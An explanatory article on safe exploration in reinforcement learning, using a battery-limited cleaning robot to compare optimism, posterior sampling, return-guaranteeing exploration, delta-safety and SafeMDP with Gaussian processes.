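Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the agent's plan always either earns close to the best achievable reward or gives the agent a good chance of learning something new.

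The best possible result at the door is 50 points, and the robot knows that the hall yields 10. Its model assigns entering a value of 50 points now and 50 for every later job, so the robot goes in. One time in five, it strands itself and loses 200 points. The robot ignores this loss when it decides, so it would still enter if the loss were 2,000 points.

Even if the robot is rescued, it might not learn to stay out. After one stranding, it has recorded the loss of 200, but in its model the action still leads to the imaginary state. If it plans ten turns ahead, it values going back in at −200 + 9 × 50 = 250 points, against 100 for ten turns in the hall. Correcting the model takes more than (4NTRmax ÷ ε)³ trials, where N is the number of states and ε here is the error the designer will accept. For three states, ten turns and an error of a tenth of Rmax, this is about 1.7 billion trials. A designer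 could set a much lower number, but if it is above one, the robot must survive its first entry to reach it.

Upper confidence bounds are a more refined form of optimism. The agent keeps a range of plausible values for each action, which narrows as it gathers data, and picks the action whose range has the highest upper end. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits Auer and Ortner's UCRL algorithm (2007) with extending the idea to reinforcement learning with near-optimal results. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) explains that the agent considers every MDP consistent with its data and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. For a state it has never visited, it assumes the maximum reward and the highest chance of getting there that the data allow. Before the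 first visit, the range for the unmeasured room covers every possible result, up to 50 points, so this robot goes in too.

### Acting on a guess

In posterior sampling, which Kosoy used as her example, the agent draws one possibility from its belief and acts as if it were true. It therefore chooses each policy with the probability, by its own belief, that the policy is best. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) divide the agent's experience into episodes of known length, and the agent updates its belief and draws again only between episodes.

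Such a robot goes through the door 80% of the time. The room is actually large with probability 0.2, regardless of what the robot drew, so the chance of a loss on the first try is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%.

The robot's gain of 4 percentage points over optimism doesn't last if it returns to the same door. When it draws the large size and stays out, it learns nothing about the room, so it draws from the same belief on its next visit. If the room is large, there is a 99% probability that the robot will have gone in by its third visit.

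| Rule | Chance of entering on the first visit | Chance of getting stranded on that visit |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, ε = 0.1, preferring the hall | 2% | 0.4% |
| Optimism | 100% | 20% |
| Posterior sampling | 80% | 16% |
| Highest expected score under the belief | 0% | 0% |

Random exploration looks the safest of the three rules on the first visit because it explores least effectively. Optimism and posterior sampling are popular because they direct the agent towards what it does not know, which here is the room it may be unable to leave.

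### What the guarantees assume

The mathematical guarantees for these rules concern reward, so they don't show that the rules are safe. They also depend on ergodicity, the assumption that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present this as a harmless technical assumption, and replace it with a requirement that the agent must be able to return with a chosen probability.

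Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with high probability, their algorithm comes close to the best achievable average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But they define the value of a policy as what it earns from the worst possible starting state. If a robot with a flat battery is stranded and never earns anything again, every policy has a value of zero, because the robot could start out stranded. The algorithm can therefore meet the guarantee even if it lets the battery run flat.

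Brafman and Tennenholtz defend this definition as the only reasonable one. They argue that if a wrong first move traps the agent somewhere bad, no algorithm without prior knowledge can be expected to guess the right move. An agent can learn to behave well only in states that it can visit many times. They consider their results "primarily interesting" where every state can be reached from every other. This defence is fair, but it means that the theorem is of no use to a designer dealing with the must-finish room.

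Other guarantees limit regret, which is the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the agent earned. According to Osband and colleagues, the regret of UCRL2, a version of UCRL, grows at most in proportion to D × S × √(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and T is the number of steps. D is the diameter, the longest expected time needed to get from any state to any other by the quickest route. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But if the robot can't get out of the room once its battery is flat, the diameter is infinite, and so is the limit on regret. The stranded robot loses at least the 10 points it could have earned in the hall on every later job.

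Fruit and colleagues remove one part of the assumption, that the agent can reach every state in the problem's description. In the video game Breakout, for example, a wall with a hole in the middle is a valid picture, but no play starting from a solid wall leads to it. UCRL keeps trying to reach such states because it assigns them a large reward. Their algorithm, TUCRL, stops considering a transition once the agent has tried the action often enough without seeing it.

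"Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes" describes TUCRL as able to explore efficiently in any finite MDP without prior knowledge. However, its first assumption is that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach. TUCRL can therefore handle states that the agent cannot reach, but its guarantee does not cover states that the agent can enter but not leave.

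For posterior sampling, Osband and colleagues make mistakes temporary by dividing time into episodes, each with a fresh start, so the agent can lose no more than one episode's reward to a single disaster. Their bound on expected regret grows with episode length, so it becomes useless if the robot's whole working life is one episode. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) points out an error in an earlier proof for learning without fresh starts and leaves the question to future research. *Posterior Sampling for Large Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a guarantee that needs no episodes, but it covers only MDPs of finite diameter and holds only after at least S⁵A steps, which is 500,000 steps for ten states and five actions.

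### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that, for a very broad class of agents, being more careful is not enough to learn to act optimally in a dangerous world, even by a lenient standard of success.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, the value of its behavior approaches the best value achievable from its current position. These environments never restart, and they may change over time or hide most of their state. The standard is lenient, because an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as possible there. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to meet this standard on average over time.

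Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. They prove that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event is accessible if the agent keeps reaching recognisable situations in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability. The result is slightly weaker for a weakly optimal agent, because the opportunities may continue but become increasingly rare.

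If the event is the agent's destruction, either the agent is eventually destroyed or it reaches a point after which it never again has a real chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A robot that can drive around a building can usually find a way to wreck itself, so one that no longer can has probably lost most of its other abilities too. They do not mean the term to apply to a chess program, which was never able to destroy itself.

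The proof has two steps, and the first shows that the agent must keep trying everything forever. Suppose the robot entered large rooms only seven times and then stopped for good, although it kept coming to their doors. A second world could be identical to the real one except that the eighth entry brings maximal reward forever. A program could describe this world, so the agent has to do well in it. But the robot sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both and never enters an eighth time. In the second world, it falls short of the best possible value by at least a fixed amount every time it comes to such a door, which contradicts the claim that it is asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of entries and for any plan that a program could carry out.

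If each attempt at a dangerous plan has a probability of at least p of destroying the agent, the agent survives n attempts with a probability of at most (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%, and its chance of surviving endless attempts is zero.

The theorem does not cover ordinary epsilon-greedy agents, which explore too little to meet the standard. An agent whose ε falls as 1/t may miss effects that appear only at very rare moments. Cohen and colleagues name three agents that meet the standard. One uses a form of posterior sampling, and the other two, BayesExp and Inq, explore whenever they expect to learn enough by doing so.

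All three agents explored a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell was a trap with probability 0.2. A trap gave a reward of −30 at every step forever, while the best cells gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. The agents started with a uniform belief over four possible contents for each cell, so they put the probability of a trap at 25%, slightly above the true figure. They still explored until they fell into traps, so the failure can't be blamed on a belief that left out the danger. An agent that left its exploring to a mentor who knew where the traps were did better than all three. The results are averages over only 20 simulations, and the agents planned just six steps ahead.

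### Does a real agent need to explore so widely?

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the result depends on requiring the agent to do well in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know that the laws won't change, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively.

Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" of this. He thinks that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, we must still either give up some knowledge, and possibly some good policies with it, or destroy ourselves.

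The reader is right about the scope of the theorem. The proof needs an agent that would risk its battery on the chance that the imaginary eighth-entry world is real. A cleaning robot only has to work in ordinary buildings, and its designer can tell it that no room brings endless reward. But Cohen is right that the designer then gives up the guarantee that the robot will ever find out if it is wrong about a door it refuses to enter. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning against asking for that guarantee.

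Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for an AI alignment newsletter, partly agreed with it. He thought an agent could explore without a single violation only if guided by a mentor who already met that standard. But he argued that some exploration is still safe. Once an agent has a good model of its world, it can look for things whose outcomes it is uncertain about but which it is confident will do no permanent harm. For example, he tries new foods without knowing whether he will like them, because he is quite sure they won't poison him. He added that this is very different from what people usually mean by exploration in reinforcement learning.

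The robot explores in Shah's sense when it tests a strip of carpet in the hall. It doesn't know how much charge the strip will use, but it knows it can get back to its charger either way. Shah's rule does not permit it to enter the unmeasured room, because it doesn't know whether the room will do permanent harm. The rule is practical, but its safety depends entirely on the model, and Shah does not explain how an agent could build a reliable model without taking risks first.

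### The cost of staying out

A robot that never goes in has the opposite problem, because it never collects the evidence that could correct its belief. If it puts the chance of a large room at 20%, has no sensor and cleans the hall every day, its estimate will still be 20% after a thousand days. If only 2% of rooms are large and staff can rescue the robot, it loses an average of 16.6 points per room by staying out. Nobody will notice a violation, and the robot's records won't show a mistake.

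Cohen and colleagues give a human example. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal.

A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward under its belief, may also stop exploring for good. In an example from the paper, one action always pays half a point. The other pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 point at every step after that, but there is a 50% chance that it never starts paying. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875 on the paper's scale, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should try. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never pay rises to 102 in 103. Another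 attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never makes one, even though the better reward may become available at the next step.

The agent in this example stops because it loses half a point on each attempt and is very unlikely to succeed, even though no attempt is dangerous. It has a stronger reason to stop when an attempt could also destroy it, and Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for a Bayes-optimal agent to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

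Another reader asked why, in that case, designers shouldn't just aim for Bayes-optimality. Cohen answered that we can say little in general about how much such an agent will explore or learn, because that depends on the prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

Suppose the robot from the room example has 100 rooms ahead of it, no sensor, and nobody to rescue it, so one stranding ends its work. If it is certain that one room in five is large, it stays in the hall and earns 10 points per room, or 1,000 in total. Now suppose it believes that half of all buildings have no large rooms and that 40% of the rooms are large in the other half. The risk at the first door is still 20%, but its expected score is about 1,490 points if it enters every room until it gets stranded, because it earns 31 points per room in a safe building. The Bayes-optimal robot therefore goes in, with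 about a 50% chance of ending up stranded for good.

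## Making sure the agent can always return

The robot in the last example had to take a risk because it could not leave a room half done. If it can stop partway, it can follow the rule of never going anywhere it might not be able to return from, and it can do this without any belief about the room's size.

### Turning back in time

As before, the robot cleans until its gauge reads 10 and then drives home, but now it can recharge and come back. In the 120-square-metre room, it cleans 80 square metres on the first trip and the other 40 on a second trip that takes 60 units. The whole job takes 160 units, compared with 140 for a robot with a battery big enough for a single trip. Because the robot does not know the area, it uses 20 extra units of charge and has to wait at the charger, but the owner does not lose it.

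The same rule works in a room of any size. The robot makes one trip for every 80 square metres, plus one for any remainder, and each trip adds 20 units of driving. The rule becomes inefficient when the charger is far away. If the door were 40 units from the charger, the robot would have only 20 units left for cleaning on each trip, so the 120-square-metre room would take six trips and 600 units.

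The robot still has to know how much charge the return will take. The way back can take more than the way out, for instance if it runs uphill. Suppose a robot uses charge only for driving, and its return can take up to 1.5 times as much as its way out. If it turns back after spending x of its 100 units, it needs x + 1.5x ≤ 100, so it must turn back by the time it has spent 40. If it waited until its gauge read 50, it could run out two-thirds of the way home. In general, a robot that starts with B units and may need k times as much charge for the return as for the way out must turn back by the time it has spent B ÷ (1 + k).

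This uncertainty matters less to the cleaning robot, because the door is close to its charger. The return from the door now takes up to 15 units instead of 10, so the robot cleans 75 square metres per trip and still needs two trips for the largest room. The robot can also test the route safely by driving 10 units out and coming straight back. This takes at most 25 units and shows how the two directions compare on that stretch of floor, but not beyond it.

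For the robot that must finish, the rule amounts to an order to stay in the hall, because it can't turn round.

### Learning a map a piece at a time

Unlike the cleaning robot, which knows its way home, a robot exploring an unfamiliar building has to learn where the corridors lead while always knowing a short enough way back. Betke, Rivest and Singh (1995) studied how much travel this requirement adds in *Piecemeal Learning of an Unknown Environment*.

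The model represents the building as a graph, a set of points joined by passages. The robot can cross any passage in either direction in one step. It sees only the passages that lead off from where it stands, but it always recognises a point it has visited before. It starts at a fixed base and must return there to refuel within B steps. If r is the length of the shortest route from the base to the farthest point, then B = (2 + α)r, where α is greater than zero. The robot can therefore reach any point and return with at least αr steps to spare. For example, if B is 100 and the farthest point is 40 steps away, α is 0.5 and the robot has 20 steps to spare on a trip to that point. Its task is to travel along every passage in as few steps as possible.

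A robot that explores as if its battery were unlimited, and breaks off whenever it runs low, can stop making progress. Suppose it uses depth-first search, in which it keeps following new passages from the last point it discovered and backtracks when there are none left. Without interruptions, it uses each passage at most twice. But a robot whose battery lasts 100 steps may wander for 50 of them before it turns back, without finding a shorter route to the point it reached. On the next trip, it spends 50 steps getting there and has to return at once. It will never get any farther, even if that point is only five steps from its base.

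Breadth-first search avoids this trap. The robot explores everything at one distance from the base before it moves on to the next distance, so it always knows a shortest path back to the base. But two points that are equally far from the base may be far from each other. On some maps, the robot travels between such points so much that the total distance it covers grows with the square of the number of passages.

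Betke and colleagues prove that a robot can safely split a search into trips if it always knows a way home of at most r steps. On each trip, it walks at most r steps to where it left off, explores for αr steps and walks at most r steps back. These limits add up to exactly B. If the uninterrupted search takes c|E| steps, where |E| is the number of passages and c is a constant, the whole exploration takes at most c|E|(1 + 2/α) steps. In the example, where α is 0.5, the returns multiply the travel by at most five. A battery of 160 steps would lower this limit to two, while a battery of 84 would raise it to 21, because the robot would spend nearly all its charge travelling to and from where it left off.

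Betke and colleagues then give two suitable searches for "city-block" maps, which are grids with rectangular obstacles that do not touch. One of them, the wavefront algorithm, spreads outwards from the base like a ripple on a pond. To save travel, the robot keeps pushing one stretch of the ripple forward instead of completing the whole circle each time. When an obstacle splits the ripple, the robot must bring both halves to the point where they meet behind the obstacle before going past it. Otherwise, it could record an unnecessarily long way home. The search takes at most 14 steps per passage, not counting the returns, though they say a more careful analysis would lower this figure.

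The other, the ray algorithm, sends the robot straight out until something blocks it, then back to the start of that line and on to the next one. The robot explores the area behind an obstacle only once it knows the shortest way home from there. Each passage takes at most two steps, or ten including the returns when α is 0.5. Betke and colleagues prove the same limit for a robot that has the complete map in advance and follows a depth-first tour of it, so on this kind of map, not knowing the layout in advance does not have to worsen the guarantee.

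### What general maps and open floors require

Few buildings are laid out as grids. *Piecemeal Graph Exploration by a Mobile Robot* (1999) extended the method to general graphs with a "nearly linear" algorithm. The best earlier algorithm took O(|E| + |V|²) steps, meaning at most a constant multiple of |E| + |V|², where |E| is the number of passages and |V| is the number of points. In a building with 1,000 points and 2,000 passages, |V|² is a million, which is 500 times the number of passages the robot has to explore.

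Later researchers reduced the extra travel further, then found a limit to how far it can fall. *Graph Exploration* (Devismes, Dieudonné and Labourel, 2024) lists two of their algorithms, which take O(|E| + |V| log²|V|) and O(|E| + |V|^(1+o(1))) steps, where o(1) shrinks towards zero as the map grows. *Optimal constrained graph exploration* (Duncan, Kobourov and Anil Kumar, 2001) considered both a robot on a rope and one with a small fuel tank. A robot on a rope can always follow it home, and a solution for the rope also gives solutions for the tank. Devismes and colleagues report that this work reduced the total to O(|E| + |V|).

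A robot with unlimited fuel can do better still. It needs at least |E| steps, and a known algorithm adds at most a constant multiple of |V|. Duncan and colleagues asked whether a robot that must keep returning could match this. Devismes and colleagues proved that it cannot, even if it knows r and α in advance. On some maps, it must repeat more of its route than a robot with unlimited fuel, but its total number of steps remains within a constant multiple of |E| + |V|.

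A cleaning robot has to pass over every patch of floor, not just learn where the passages lead. In *A Constant-Factor Approximation Algorithm for Online Coverage Path Planning with Energy Constraint*, Dutta and Sharma (2019) divide an unknown area containing a charging station into squares the size of the robot. Their robot explores depth-first, turns back when it has just enough energy to reach the station, and later resumes where it stopped. When moving outwards, it only enters squares that are one step farther from the station than its current square. This avoids the trap that Betke and colleagues found, in which a robot reaches a nearby square by a long detour and mistakes the detour for the only way home.

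Dutta and Sharma prove that the number of trips and the total distance are at most ten times those of the best plan made with a complete map. Earlier guarantees for unknown areas got worse as the battery grew relative to the robot, at first in proportion to the ratio of the two and in later work in proportion to its logarithm. A factor of ten is still loose, since it allows 20 trips for a job that needs two. In simulation, the best earlier algorithm made the robot travel up to 2.53 times as far as theirs did. Their proof assumes that energy use is proportional to distance, so a robot whose return might take 1.5 times as much energy would have to keep a larger reserve.

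More recent planners are designed for messier spaces. As the robot moves, the planner in *C* (2025) builds a sparse map of points near obstacles and unexplored ground. Every point can be reached from every other, and a robot at a dead end takes the shortest known route to the nearest unfinished point beside its earlier path. The map never has more than three times as many links as points, which keeps the calculation fast. The survey *Coverage Path Planning* (2026) describes two alternatives to going home and starting again. The robot can cover the most useful part of the area on one charge, or a mobile charger can come to meet it. Scheduling the recharging makes all of these methods slower to compute.

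### Delta-safety

All of these algorithms rely on the rover being able to drive back the way it came. A rover that slides down the wall of a crater may not be able to climb out again. Moldovan and Abbeel, who criticize the ergodicity assumption, ask how likely the agent is to get back when it isn't sure how its environment works.

They imagine that somebody may recall the agent at any time. The agent follows an outbound policy πₒ until the recall at time T finds it in state S_T, and then switches to a return policy πᵣ. The outbound policy is δ-safe, or delta-safe, if some return policy satisfies:

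E_β E_πₒ [ Pr(the agent reaches home from S_T using πᵣ) ] ≥ δ

The averages are over the agent's belief β about its world, where the outbound policy takes it, and the time of the recall. The designer chooses δ, and a δ of 0.95 means the agent must have at least a 95% chance of getting home. Moldovan and Abbeel usually assume that the recall is equally likely to come at each step if it has not come already.

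Because the definition averages over recall times, safe moments can offset dangerous ones. If the must-finish robot enters the unmeasured room without looking, it has an 80% chance of coming back. But if half of all recalls reach it in the hall before it enters, the policy's average chance of returning is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. A designer who wants to limit the risk at the door should apply the limit there, as with the chance constraint.

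Moldovan and Abbeel considered three simpler definitions and found a counterexample to each. Safety is a property of the policy, not of individual states or actions, so keeping the agent to a list of safe states and actions does not work. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of jamming a wheel each time it crosses a raised doorsill. A policy that crosses once is 99% safe, one that crosses 100 times has only a 37% chance of avoiding a jam, and one that never stops crossing is certain to jam. The doorsill and the action of crossing it are the same in all three cases.

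The definition also requires a single return policy for the whole belief, because the agent may not know which way leads home even if every world it considers possible has one. For example, the robot might go through a one-way door into a lobby with two exits, one leading back to the charger and the other to a flight of stairs. If it thinks the two exits are equally likely to lead to the charger, it is certain that a way home exists but has only a 50% chance of choosing it. The return policy chooses actions from the state alone, so the definition does not account for anything the robot might learn on the way back.

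Averaging the possible worlds into one is misleading too. Suppose the robot has to climb a ramp to get home, and there is a 90% chance that it can always climb the ramp and a 10% chance that it never can. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, so the robot has a 99.9% chance of getting home within three attempts. In reality, if the first attempt fails, the others will too, so the chance is still 90%.

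Moldovan and Abbeel prove that, under the correct definition, deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. They show how to turn any instance of 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle about whether true and false values can be assigned to meet a list of conditions, into a world with a home state. The agent has a δ-safe policy in that world only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding safe policies in every case would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

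### Planning the return first

Their way round this is to replace the constraint with a stricter one that is easier to check. The planner uses the averaged model after all, but deducts a penalty from every action whose results are uncertain:

σ(s, a) = Σ E_β[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ]

Here P is the unknown transition probability, p is its average under the belief, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The penalty is zero when the agent knows what the action does. The planner then works in two steps:

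1. It finds the return policy with the best penalised chance of getting home, and records that chance, v(s), for every state s.
2. It finds the outbound policy that collects the most reward and new information, provided that the average of v over recall times, after further penalties for uncertain moves, is at least δ.

The problem can be split into two steps because the return policy affects the second step only through v. The first step is an ordinary MDP and the second is a constrained MDP, and efficient methods exist for both. After each move, the agent updates its belief and plans again.

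For the ramp, the penalty is −0.18. The value v of standing at the bottom satisfies v = −0.18 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1v, so v = 0.8. The true chance of getting home is 0.9, so the planner treats a 10% risk as 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same doubling in their own tests. The agent will reject some trips that meet the designer's limit, but as long as its belief is right, it won't accept one that breaks the limit.

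The first test of the method used simple grids in which each square had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it saw the heights of the neighbouring squares whenever it moved. An explorer based on R-max, the optimistic algorithm, dropped into places it could not leave. The safe explorer put off one drop until it had seen enough of the map to find a way back. On average, the agent explored more of the grid with the safety constraint, because an agent that gets stuck early stops exploring.

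The larger test simulated a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre patch of Mars, using height measurements taken from orbit. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. It moved between squares 20 metres wide for 15,000 steps, measuring nearby ground more accurately than distant ground. Moldovan and Abbeel scored each run by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

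| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, and even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much. A rover that applied the 0.98 limit to the averaged model, without the penalty, did as badly as the one with no limit. This is good evidence that the agent has to account for uncertainty in the return, although the table gives only one figure per level for one patch of ground. Among the constrained rovers, the one that accepted the most risk learned the most. A level of 1.0 was impossible to meet, so somebody still has to decide what chance of losing the rover is acceptable.

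### Learning how to return

This kind of planner needs a model of the terrain, or at least a belief about it. Designers may have neither for a robot arm handling loose objects, and the agent then has to learn how to return by trial and error, just as it learns the job.

In *Leave No Trace* (2018), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues train two policies together. One does the task, and the other returns the agent to its starting conditions so that it can try again. Training the second policy also produces an estimate of how well the agent could recover after taking a given action in a given state. If the estimate for the next action falls below a threshold, the agent abandons the attempt and starts back immediately. A person has to reset the agent only when it fails to return, and the experiments showed that this could greatly reduce manual resets.

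*Recovery RL*, published in 2020 by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, also uses two policies, but the second only has to get the agent out of danger. The agent estimates the probability that an action will lead to a violation, and hands control to the recovery policy when the estimate is too high. It learns its first estimates from data gathered before it starts the task, including examples of violations. Having a separate recovery policy lets the task policy learn to maximize reward without having to balance it against safety.

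Both methods replace a proof with a learned estimate, which is least reliable in places unlike those where the agent has practised. If the cleaning robot has returned from hard floors hundreds of times, it may predict a safe return from its first thick carpet simply because the carpet is also flat. The agent also needs examples of failed returns to learn to recognise them. These methods are therefore suitable when a failure means that somebody has to pick the robot up, but not when even one failure is unacceptable.

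### Reversibility as the default

A designer can also apply the idea of a safe return to single actions. *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions* (Gavšin, 2011) builds a safety system on the rule "Don't Do Things You Can't Undo". The designer writes specific rules for the situations they foresee. Where none of these rules applies, the robot may take only reversible actions.

Specific rules need to take priority over the default of reversibility, because much useful work is irreversible. A cleaning robot cannot put the dirt back as it was, so it could not clean if reversibility were its only rule. A specific rule can permit cleaning, while the default covers unfamiliar things the robot meets. The designer also has to decide which parts of the state the robot must be able to restore. Every movement uses charge, for example, but that hardly matters if the robot can get back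 to its charger.

Gavšin gives the robot two ways to judge whether it can undo an action. Without a model of the world, the robot looks for similar situations in its past data and measures how close it came to the original state when it tried to reverse the action. With a model, it simulates the action and calculates how much effort it would take to get back. In simulations with two different robots, the method without a model also led them to avoid obstacles as a by-product, probably because a robot that drives into a wall and then reverses by the same amount does not end up where it started.

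The model-based method let the robot push a movable obstacle when it could undo the push, and in simulated and real tests this helped it cover more of the floor. This rule is more useful than a ban on touching furniture. A cleaning robot could push a light chair across open floor, because it could drive round and push it back, but it would not push the chair if that would wedge the chair in a corner.

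### Harm on the way, and returns that fail

A robot that can always return to where it started can still do damage, such as knocking over a vase. Chuchro (2022), in *Simulating Coverage Path Planning with Roomba*, simulated a robot vacuum in unknown rooms where every free square was reachable from every other, so it could never trap itself. A simple program that mixed spirals with random turns covered 96% of the floor but hit obstacles 268 times in an hour of simulated cleaning. Versions trained by reinforcement learning had between 32 and 64 collisions but covered only 55% to 74% of the floor. Chuchro calls these results preliminary because training stopped after 800 episodes.

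The designer therefore needs a separate constraint to limit damage along the way. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their method can include one, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a predefined set of safe states and actions. The method can also require the agent to return within a set time, which matters if a robot could block a fire exit while it looks for a way back.

The agent may also be wrong about whether it can return. A door may lock behind the robot, or somebody may unplug its charger while it is away. Betke and colleagues assume that every passage works in both directions, which rules out one-way doors. Devismes and colleagues point out that a robot may be unable to explore a whole map with one-way passages, because it can't always backtrack. Moldovan and Abbeel treat a door that might lock as an uncertainty in the agent's belief, so the agent can weigh the risk, but only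 if the designer has included it.

Gavšin's robot has a similar difficulty when it has neither a reliable model nor experience of a similar action. It could test whether a push is reversible by making the push, but if it isn't, the robot finds out too late. Sometimes it can make the test smaller, by nudging the chair a centimetre instead of a metre or driving a short way down a ramp. It can't do this with a latch, because the door either locks or it doesn't, so it has to judge what is on the other side from evidence it can gather before going through.

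## Inferring the safety of places not yet visited

Many dangers build up gradually. A wet floor usually becomes slippery over a metre or two, so a robot that measures the grip under its wheels also learns something about the floor just ahead. The robot's safe set is the states and actions that it can currently show to be safe from its data and assumptions. It can use its grip measurements to enlarge this set without ever leaving it.

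### How far one reading reaches

The safety margin at a point is the gap between what the robot measures there and the safety limit. For the cleaning robot, the margin is the grip it has minus the grip it needs to brake. The floor is safe wherever the margin is zero or more.

Suppose the robot reads a margin of 0.6 with a sensor that is wrong by at most 0.1, and the margin changes by at most 0.2 per metre. The true margin where the robot stands is at least 0.5, so it can't fall to zero in less than 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 metres. The robot can therefore drive up to 2.5 metres in any direction, even over floor it has not visited.

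The limit on the rate of change is a Lipschitz constant, written L. If l(s′) is the lowest margin that the data allow at a point s′, and d(s, s′) is the distance between s and s′, then s is safe if:

l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ 0

Each new reading can extend the set. If the robot drives 2 metres and reads 0.4, the margin there is at least 0.3, which certifies another 1.5 metres. The steps get shorter as the margin shrinks, and the robot stops before it reaches the slippery part.

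The agent may also stop exploring too early. Suppose it divides the floor into squares 1 metre wide and needs a lower bound of at least 0.2 on the margin to certify the next square. Its reading could be 0.1 too low, and it subtracts another 0.1 as a precaution, so it can count on reaching that bound only where the true margin is at least 0.4. With squares half a metre wide, it would need a bound of only 0.1, so a true margin of 0.3 would be enough.

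The robot measures the 0.6, and the manufacturer can test the sensor's error. But the 0.2 per metre is an assumption, and everything the robot concludes about floor it hasn't visited depends on that assumption.

### Estimating the margin and its uncertainty

A bound based on a single worst-case rate doesn't account for trends. If the margin has stayed at 0.6 for several metres, for example, it probably won't collapse in the next one. A Gaussian process can use this information. It is a probability distribution over functions, which here are the ways the margin might vary across the floor. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the margins at two points are correlated, and the correlation usually weakens with distance. The robot can then use its readings to calculate a best estimate and a standard deviation for the margin at every point, including points it has never visited.

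Suppose that before any reading the margin at each point has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The margins at two points d metres apart have a correlation of k = exp(−d² ÷ 50), and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.05. After one reading of 0.6, the estimate at distance d is 0.6k ÷ 1.0025, and its variance is 1 − k² ÷ 1.0025. The robot's lower bound is two standard deviations below the estimate. The robot then drives 1 metre and reads 0.6 again.

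| Distance from the first reading | Lower bound after one reading | Lower bound after two readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 2 m | −0.22 | 0.34 |
| 3 m | −0.60 | 0.10 |

From the first reading, the robot can certify about 1.4 metres of floor as safe. The second reading extends this to 3.3 metres because it provides evidence that the margin is not falling. If the second reading had been 0.4, the lower bound at 2 metres would have been just below zero, and the robot would have had to stop before that point.

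These bounds are reliable only if the kernel fits the real floors. If it assumes the floors are smoother than they are, the bounds will be too narrow for places farther ahead of the robot. The calculation also slows down as readings accumulate, because its running time grows with the cube of their number. Ten times as many readings take about a thousand times as long.

### SafeMDP step by step

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined these estimates with the requirement that the agent can always return. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, is for an agent that knows where each action leads but not which places are safe. It works as follows:

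1. The designer supplies an initial safe set, within which the agent can travel between any two states. A single state is enough if the agent can stay there.
2. The agent calculates a lower and an upper bound on the margin at every state. It keeps the tightest bounds it has found so far, so a lower bound never falls.
3. It certifies every state that passes the Lipschitz test from a state it may already visit.
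4. It adds a certified state to the set it may visit only if it can step there from that set and get back through certified states.
5. It looks for states in that set where a reading as high as the upper bound would certify somewhere new. From these, it picks the one with the widest gap between its bounds and takes the shortest safe path there.
6. It takes a reading, updates the estimates and repeats the process until the widest gap is smaller than a chosen accuracy ε.

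The agent uses the pessimistic bound to decide where it may go and the optimistic bound to decide where to measure. It doesn't keep measuring the middle of a floor it has already certified as safe, because no reading there could add to the set of places known to be safe.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state. With the same probability, after a finite number of readings, it certifies everything that any equally cautious agent could certify to accuracy ε. A safe area stays unexplored if the agent can reach it only by crossing an unsafe strip. The proof assumes that the Lipschitz constant and the limit on how rough the margin can be under the chosen kernel are correct.

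The algorithm was tested on a simulated Mars rover crossing a real patch of terrain, 120 by 70 metres, divided into squares 1 metre wide. The rover could climb slopes up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm treated anything above 25 degrees as unsafe. The patch had a hill that the rover couldn't climb and a crater that it couldn't leave. Each version of the algorithm ran until it had taken 525 readings or attempted an unsafe action.

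| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area with no unsafe action |
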